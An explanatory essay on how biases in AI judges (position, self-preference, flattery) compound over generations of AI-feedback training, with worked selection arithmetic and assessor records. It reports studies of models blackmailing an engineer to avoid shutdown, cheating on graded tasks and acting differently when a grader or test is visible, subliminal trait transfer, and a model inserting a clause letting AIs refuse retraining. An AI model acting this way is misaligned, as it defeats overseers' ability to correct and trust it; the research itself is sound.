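For the example of flattery, the bias that matters most is agreement with the user. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for this bias and others, including length and position. For each bias, the researchers take 500 comparisons labelled by people and alter the answers to introduce the feature, so that they can attribute a change in the judge's preference to it. Except when testing for length, they leave out pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. Without such a limit, a judge that liked long answers could seem to like flattery.

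*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order of answers affected four open-weight judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Each judge compared answers to 194 prompts and saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so these judges were responding to the order itself.

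Position bias changes a model less than its size suggests. Position is not a trait of the answer, so if the order is random, it doesn't covary with any trait, and the bias only dilutes the judge's other preferences. The bias would do more damage in a pipeline that always showed the newest model's answer first, because being new would then raise an answer's fitness.

### Text like the judge's own

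Many studies have found that judges favour answers from themselves or from related models, but a model's own answers may really be better. Awuni and colleagues show that it can be misleading to measure bias by comparing how often a judge backs its own family with how often it backs the other families. In their study, these scores almost exactly tracked the strength of the answers. The Qwen judge appeared to give its family an extra 16 percentage points and the Yi judge appeared unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

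The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Each family received more support from its own judge than from the other three. The gap averaged 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for blind human ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect, although the human raters often disagreed with each other. No judge scored text it had written, so the result cannot be explained by judges recognizing their own answers.

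Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability they gave it in text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This correlation does not prove that predictability caused the preference. If predictability did cause it, the judge's own prior would be part of the fitness, and selection would favour outputs the judge would have been likely to write.

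Another explanation for apparent self-preference is that a judge that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it sometimes chooses its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges were nearly as likely to vote for the replacement as for their own answer. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

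The remaining self-preference varies between models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers practically no advantage over those of other models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Larger models generally showed more self-preference, so results from small judges may understate the problem.

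Clear criteria do not eliminate the bias either. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models to check answers against rubrics that a program could also check. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The ratio is this large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.

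For medical conversations, where many criteria were subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to this bias than those about accuracy. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

How much this matters for training depends on whose answers compete. If the pool contains several models' answers, favouring one author raises the share of that author's habits. If a model ranks only its own answers, favouring their author changes nothing, because they all have the same one. The result then depends on how often the model ranks its wrong answers above its right ones, and whether it prefers its most predictable answers. A judge's uncertainty, which Roytburg and colleagues separate from true self-preference, still weakens selection for correct answers in such a loop.

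### How often judges recognise the better answer

AI judges have long done well on material that people find easy to assess. By 2022, Bai and colleagues' models identified the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in well over 90% of 221 test comparisons, and the researchers had to write harder ones. Good judges are also often right when a program can check the answer. In Pombal and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted the result of 95% of the coding tests, though a developer could run the tests instead.

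Open-ended answers are harder to judge, for people as well as models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained human raters, who could call ties, gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs. On those pairs, the panel of AI judges matched them 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1% of the time.

Research proposals are even harder to judge, because nobody can check them quickly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements in pairs. Discussing disagreements and keeping only judgments made with strong confidence raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, with an estimated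 agreement of 77%.

Baig and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite of two proposals 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

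A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the announcement of *TASTE*, objected that both the researchers and Fable 5 had too few resources. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might change both their scores. The labels also record expert opinion, not whether the research would have succeeded.

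*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. A summary of the paper on Hugging Face reports a persistent optimism bias in current models. Equal optimism about all proposals would be harmless in a judge that only ranks them, but it weakens selection when the judge passes or fails them, because sound and unsound proposals then pass at similar rates.

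Suppose half the proposals are good and a model trains on the winners of random pairs. By the pairwise formula, a judge that is right about 77% of the time when one proposal is good and the other bad raises the share of good proposals to 63.5% in one round. A judge that is right 60% of the time raises it to 55%. At 50%, the share stays the same, and selection acts only on the judge's preferences for length or style. Real batches would be harder to judge than those in *TASTE*, which kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores.

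### Improving the judge

The simplest remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any other information in the judgments of the pairs whose winner changed, which were more than half of the total in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

Changing what judges are asked to do can reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found it much weaker when judges scored answers individually, with or without a rubric, than when they compared two answers directly. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced it further. Asking judges to reason before deciding works less reliably. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, with more self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce it on the instruction-following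 test.

Bai and colleagues instead limited the weight of any one judgment. When their judge wrote out its reasoning, it gave nearly 100% probability to one answer every time, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Restricting the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the assistant behave better. This caps the preferred answer's fitness advantage at 1.5 to 1, whatever the judge's reason for preferring it. Using 16 principles instead of one made the preference model more robust, and rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction also seemed to help.

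Panels of judges are the most general remedy. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from using different families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced between families.

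A panel of AI judges can't correct a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. AI judges could therefore agree closely with one another while measuring something different from what people meant by wordiness.

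Voting can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 65% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if each judge also picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the majority picks the longer one 65% of the time. The judges agree equally often in both cases, so distinguishing accuracy from bias requires controlled pairs or ratings from people.

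## What AI feedback selects for over several generations

A judge with a mild preference changes a model only a little in one round. Over several generations, the same preference can have almost no further effect, or it can come to determine the models' output completely. The outcome depends on what each round starts from and on whether the judge changes along with the models.

A chain is easiest to predict when its judge is independent and fixed. The chain moves towards whichever of the models' readily produced outputs the judge approves, and how far it moves depends on the reference model. Suppose the base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the judge gives the rarer answer twice the fitness. If every round uses the base model as its reference, the rarer answer rises to 57% and stays there. If each round uses the latest model instead, it reaches 84% after three rounds.

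### A judge that shares the model's tendencies

Many judges are not independent of the model they judge. In a self-rewarding loop, a model scores its own answers and trains on the ones it scores highest. A judge that is an earlier version of the model, or from the same family, may also share most of its tendencies. An answer's fitness then tends to rise with its prior probability, so selection makes common answers more common.

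A *proportional judge* illustrates how large this effect could be. It assigns each answer a fitness equal to the probability that it would give that answer itself, and it starts as a copy of the base model. If the base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, their weights after one round are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The common answer's share therefore rises to 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%, regardless of its quality.

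What happens next depends on whether the developer updates the reference, the judge, both or neither.

| Reference in each round | Judge in each round | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Original judge | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Latest model | Original judge | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Base model | Latest model | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Latest model | Latest model | 69% | 84% | 96% |

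The base model's odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of the common answer. With a moving reference and the original judge, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5. When the latest model is both reference and judge, each round squares the odds, so they rise from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1 and then 25.6 over three rounds.

A fixed reference does not stop the chain from drifting if the judge keeps changing. A developer who pulls every new model back towards the base model but upgrades the judge each time gets the same 84% as one who moves the reference and keeps the same judge.

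How far the common answer can go depends on how strongly the judge favours probable answers. Let fitness be the judge's probability raised to a power γ, so that γ = 1 gives the proportional judge and γ = 0 gives a judge that ignores probability. With a fixed reference and the latest model as judge, the logarithm of the common answer's odds, L, follows:

L_{t+1} = L_0 + γ L_t

If γ is below 1, L settles at L_0 / (1 − γ). The common answer ends at 69% for γ = 0.5 and 98% for γ = 0.9. If γ is 1 or more, it approaches 100%.

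Real judges also respond to quality. Suppose the correct answer is the rarer one, and the judge doubles its fitness for being correct, on top of the proportional preference. The latest model is both reference and judge. If the correct answer starts at 40%, it rises to 47%, 61% and 83% over three rounds. If it starts at 30%, it falls to 27%, 21% and 13%. At a starting share of one third, the bonus for being correct exactly offsets the penalty for being rare. The same judge can therefore improve a model on some questions and make it worse on questions where the correct answer starts out too rare, and an average score could hide the losses.

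### How real self-judging loops compare

The assumption of a proportional judge cannot hold exactly for long texts. Awuni and colleagues' judges gave tokens from their own family about twice the probability of others. Over 100 tokens, that would multiply to a factor of about 10^30, yet the family effect averaged only 6.7 percentage points. The assumption is more plausible for broad kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, than for exact wordings. In the example, a proportional judge that followed the Luce choice rule would pick the common answer over the rarer one 60% of the time, which is not wildly different from the biases researchers have measured.

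*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of models that judge their own work. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model then criticised its translation, rewrote it and kept the new version only if it scored that version higher than the previous one. The loop ran for ten rounds, and the models' weights never changed.

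A graduate student scored samples of the Yoruba translations from before and after the ten rounds of rewriting, on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. The translations had not measurably improved, but the models increasingly overrated their own work. GPT-4's scores went from 8.1 points too high to 14.6 points too high, and Gemini's went from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-4's score for one sentence about diabetic mice rose from −11 to 0 over two rewrites, while the human score was −11 at both the start and the end.

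Some of this widening would happen even without a preference for familiar text. When a judge's scores are noisy, a loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions accumulates overestimates. The measure also covers only a model's own output, so it can't separate favouritism from general leniency. The loop did help when mistakes were easy to spot. In a task that required a text to include about 30 specific concepts, GPT-3.5 covered all of them about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by the fifth round, though its own estimate of its progress rose faster.

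Xu and colleagues found that larger model size and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. The effect of size is now less clear, because Roytburg and colleagues later found that true self-preference was generally greater in larger models.

Growth over several generations also depends on the training method. Roe and colleagues found it mainly when preference training continued from the latest model. They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2. They also point out that users' preferences may drift towards the habits of the models they talk to, in which case human judges would not stay fully independent either.

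A small preference can also spread through commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins, from GPT-5.1 onwards, to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Deep Feed (2026), by GPT-5.4 the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate nearly 80 times that in other traffic.

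The habit also spread into wider training data through a loop that included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers. A reward for one personality could therefore change the starting tendencies of others. OpenAI's account does not specify whether an AI judge supplied the reward, but a reward from an AI judge could have the same effect.

### Traits the judge cannot see

Mentions of goblins are easy to spot in an answer, so a developer can tell the judge to penalise them. The judge misses other traits entirely. If such a trait does not covary with the judge's approval, the Price equation implies that selection does not change how common it is. The trait then persists or fades towards the prior, depending on how faithfully each model copies the last. If the trait tends to accompany something the judge rewards, it spreads too.

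Suppose half of a model's answers are formal. Of these, 30% overstate their certainty, compared with 10% of the informal ones, so the overall rate is 20%. The judge cannot detect overstatement but gives formal answers twice the fitness of informal ones. After one round, two-thirds of the answers are formal and 23% overstate their certainty. With a moving reference, nearly all the answers eventually become formal and the rate of overstatement approaches 30%. It goes no higher because the judge gives all formal answers the same fitness.

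A trait can also pass between models through text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A second model trains on the numbers and sometimes picks up the obsession, even opening its answers with "Purrfect!"

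A judge that ranks sequences can't select against a trait that all of them carry equally. If sequences from several models compete, the model that writes the most highly rated ones spreads its trait, even if the judge rates only the arithmetic.

It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and also found it in a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a Gemma model. But the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models. If the LoRA explanation is right, chains that retrain all the weights may be at less risk than these experiments suggest.

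### Changing the prior or changing the fitness

A developer who dislikes where a chain is heading can change the judge, and therefore the fitness, or change the prior by altering what the models have learned before the judge scores anything. In the calculations, either change multiplies the odds. With a moving reference, a tenfold increase in an answer's starting odds has the same effect as just over three rounds with a judge that doubles the odds each round. However, a judge scores only the situations that come up in training, while the prior also affects how a model behaves in situations that training never covered.

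In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches at Anthropic to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that Claude 4 models misbehaved there largely because their safety training consisted mostly of chats. When a model had to act through software tools, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, which included science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

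The researchers first used Claude to generate dilemmas resembling the tests, and had a judge model keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model they used at the time was even less effective.

They got much better results by changing what the answers contained. In one version, they gave the assistant extra instructions about ethics while it wrote, then removed the instructions before training. Its answers discussed its values more, and misbehaviour after training fell to about 3%. Another data set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens as the test-like dilemmas did with 85 million. Claude rewrote each answer in this data set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.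 Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

The most direct attempts to change the prior involved training the model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not deal with blackmail. The benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that such training would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

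A study by Chloe Li's team, reported in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, shows more plainly what a prior does. The team trained two copies of a model on different documents, then trained both on the same statements about which cheeses it liked. The first copy's documents explained these tastes by pro-American values, and the second's explained them by affordability. The first copy went on to take pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. The cheese statements fitted both explanations equally well, so the difference came from the copies' priors.

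The same method cut Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful behaviour in shutdown dilemmas from 54% to 7%. The team has not tested whether the improvement would persist through reinforcement learning.

Changing what training rewards can also have wide effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness on a small share of the data. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training without any health or science data still improved its results on health tests.

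Training on a reward can leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It misbehaved more widely only when the researchers said they would grade it and made a grader clearly visible.

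Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good results on the prompts a judge scores are therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. When The Decoder wrote about OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches in June, no one had directly compared them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is now improving its reinforcement learning environments and its pre-training data.

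### Does human data lose its hold on model values?

These results might suggest that AI feedback weakens the influence of human data on a model's values. Models first learn values from human text, and each round of feedback then shifts those values toward an AI's preferences. When the reference model is updated each round and the judge stays fixed, the starting model's contribution to the log odds stays constant while the judge's contribution grows with every round.

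AI systems have also taken over other parts of the process. Language models generated the documents and stories in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data to correct ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. People still chose the problems and the benchmarks that defined success.

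When a model writes training documents, its own tendencies can enter the next model's prior without any judge evaluating them. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. Models trained on the documents never agreed to objectionable retraining. This is one person's account, and the clause may not have caused the training to fail. Still, a developer who did not read the instructions closely could easily miss such an addition.

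There is also some experimental evidence that taking people out of a loop changes what it produces. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared invented languages developed by pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs playing a communication game. All three kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably. The languages from pairs of models had less variation and reused labels for different meanings more often than those from human pairs. Having one human partner was enough to make the languages more like the human ones. But the experiment used a single model, Llama 3 70B, and a vocabulary for coloured shapes, which is very different from moral values.

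One reply is that the judge was also trained on human data. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that training on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. A judge needs some of that understanding to apply a word like "harmless".

This is a good reply to the claim that AI feedback replaces human values with alien ones, but it doesn't show that the feedback preserves the mix of values in human text. In the worked example, the original judge learned only from the same human text as the base model, but with a moving reference it turns a 60–40 split into 84–16 after three rounds. Human data determines which answer wins, but the minority answer loses most of its share. The judge may also have acquired preferences that people don't have.

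A second reply is that people write the principles the judge applies, but the judge's reading of those principles can change with how many there are. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges are more lenient about a rule when it appears in a longer list. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only a rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that an answer recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke the rule. When it was given OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains that rule, it found no violation.

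In every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. So if a developer adds principles between generations, the judge could become more lenient about the old ones even if their wording stays the same. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but asking for structured reasoning did not reliably help.

Finally, human data keeps entering the chain because developers go on training new models on human text and conversations, and its effect depends on its share of the training data. In the fastest case of the worked example, where the latest model is both reference and judge, the common answer settles at 75% if human data with the original 60–40 split makes up half of every training set. If human data makes up only a tenth, the common answer settles at 96%, so a little human data keeps the rarer answer from disappearing but preserves little of its original share.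 New text from the internet may not all be human data, since models wrote a growing part of it.

The inference is therefore too strong about human influence in general, but more convincing about minority views and values, which can lose influence even when the judge learned from human text.

### What an assessor should record

Someone assessing a chain can't tell from the final model alone whether a change came from the prior, the judge or the retraining procedure, so they need records of every generation.

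| What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Starting model, reference model, penalty strength, length of training | How much of the earlier models' tendencies each round keeps |
| Source of all training data, including who or what wrote it | How much human data enters, and what a writing model may have added |
| Judge's version, full instructions and training data | Whether the judge has inherited changes from the chain |
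| Each judge's scores for one unchanging set of answers | Whether fitness has changed |
| Trait rates in all outputs, in accepted outputs and in the next model | Whether selection or learning caused a change |
| Blind human ratings of a sample from each generation | Whether the judge's approval still matches quality |
| The weights of every generation | What changed that the judge could not see |

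The trait rates are easy to collect, and they separate the two terms of the Price equation. In the earlier flattery example, training moved the model only halfway to the approved mix. A developer who did not record the rate of flattery among accepted answers would therefore see only half of the judge's effect. The rest might appear when a later model copies its data more faithfully.

The record should include the judge's verdict on each rule alone as well as on the whole list, to reveal the leniency that Liao and colleagues found. It should also include the judge's and the human raters' average scores for each new model. A growing gap between these averages was the main warning sign in the translation experiment, where the judge's scores alone would have shown steady progress.

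Testing behaviour takes more care across several generations of models than within one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that the company repeats on successive models, but warns that a scenario one generation found realistic may look artificial to the next. A falling rate of misbehaviour could then mean only that newer models recognise the test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test requires heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models. Assessors should also record behaviour in real use.

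Generations of feedback could also produce a model that pursues the judge's approval instead of the qualities the judge was supposed to reward. These two kinds of model can look identical when the judge rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, OpenAI researchers use synthetic documents to make a model believe that the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another, then check which it follows. The experiment with flawed tasks suggests a simpler additional check, which is to give each generation the same requests with and without a visible grader.

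Detecting traits that leave no trace in the text requires examining the model's internals. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in retrained models with the same neurons in the models they came from. They used models with known hidden behaviours, including some that had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover the behaviours. An assessor can make this comparison only if the developer has kept the earlier weights.
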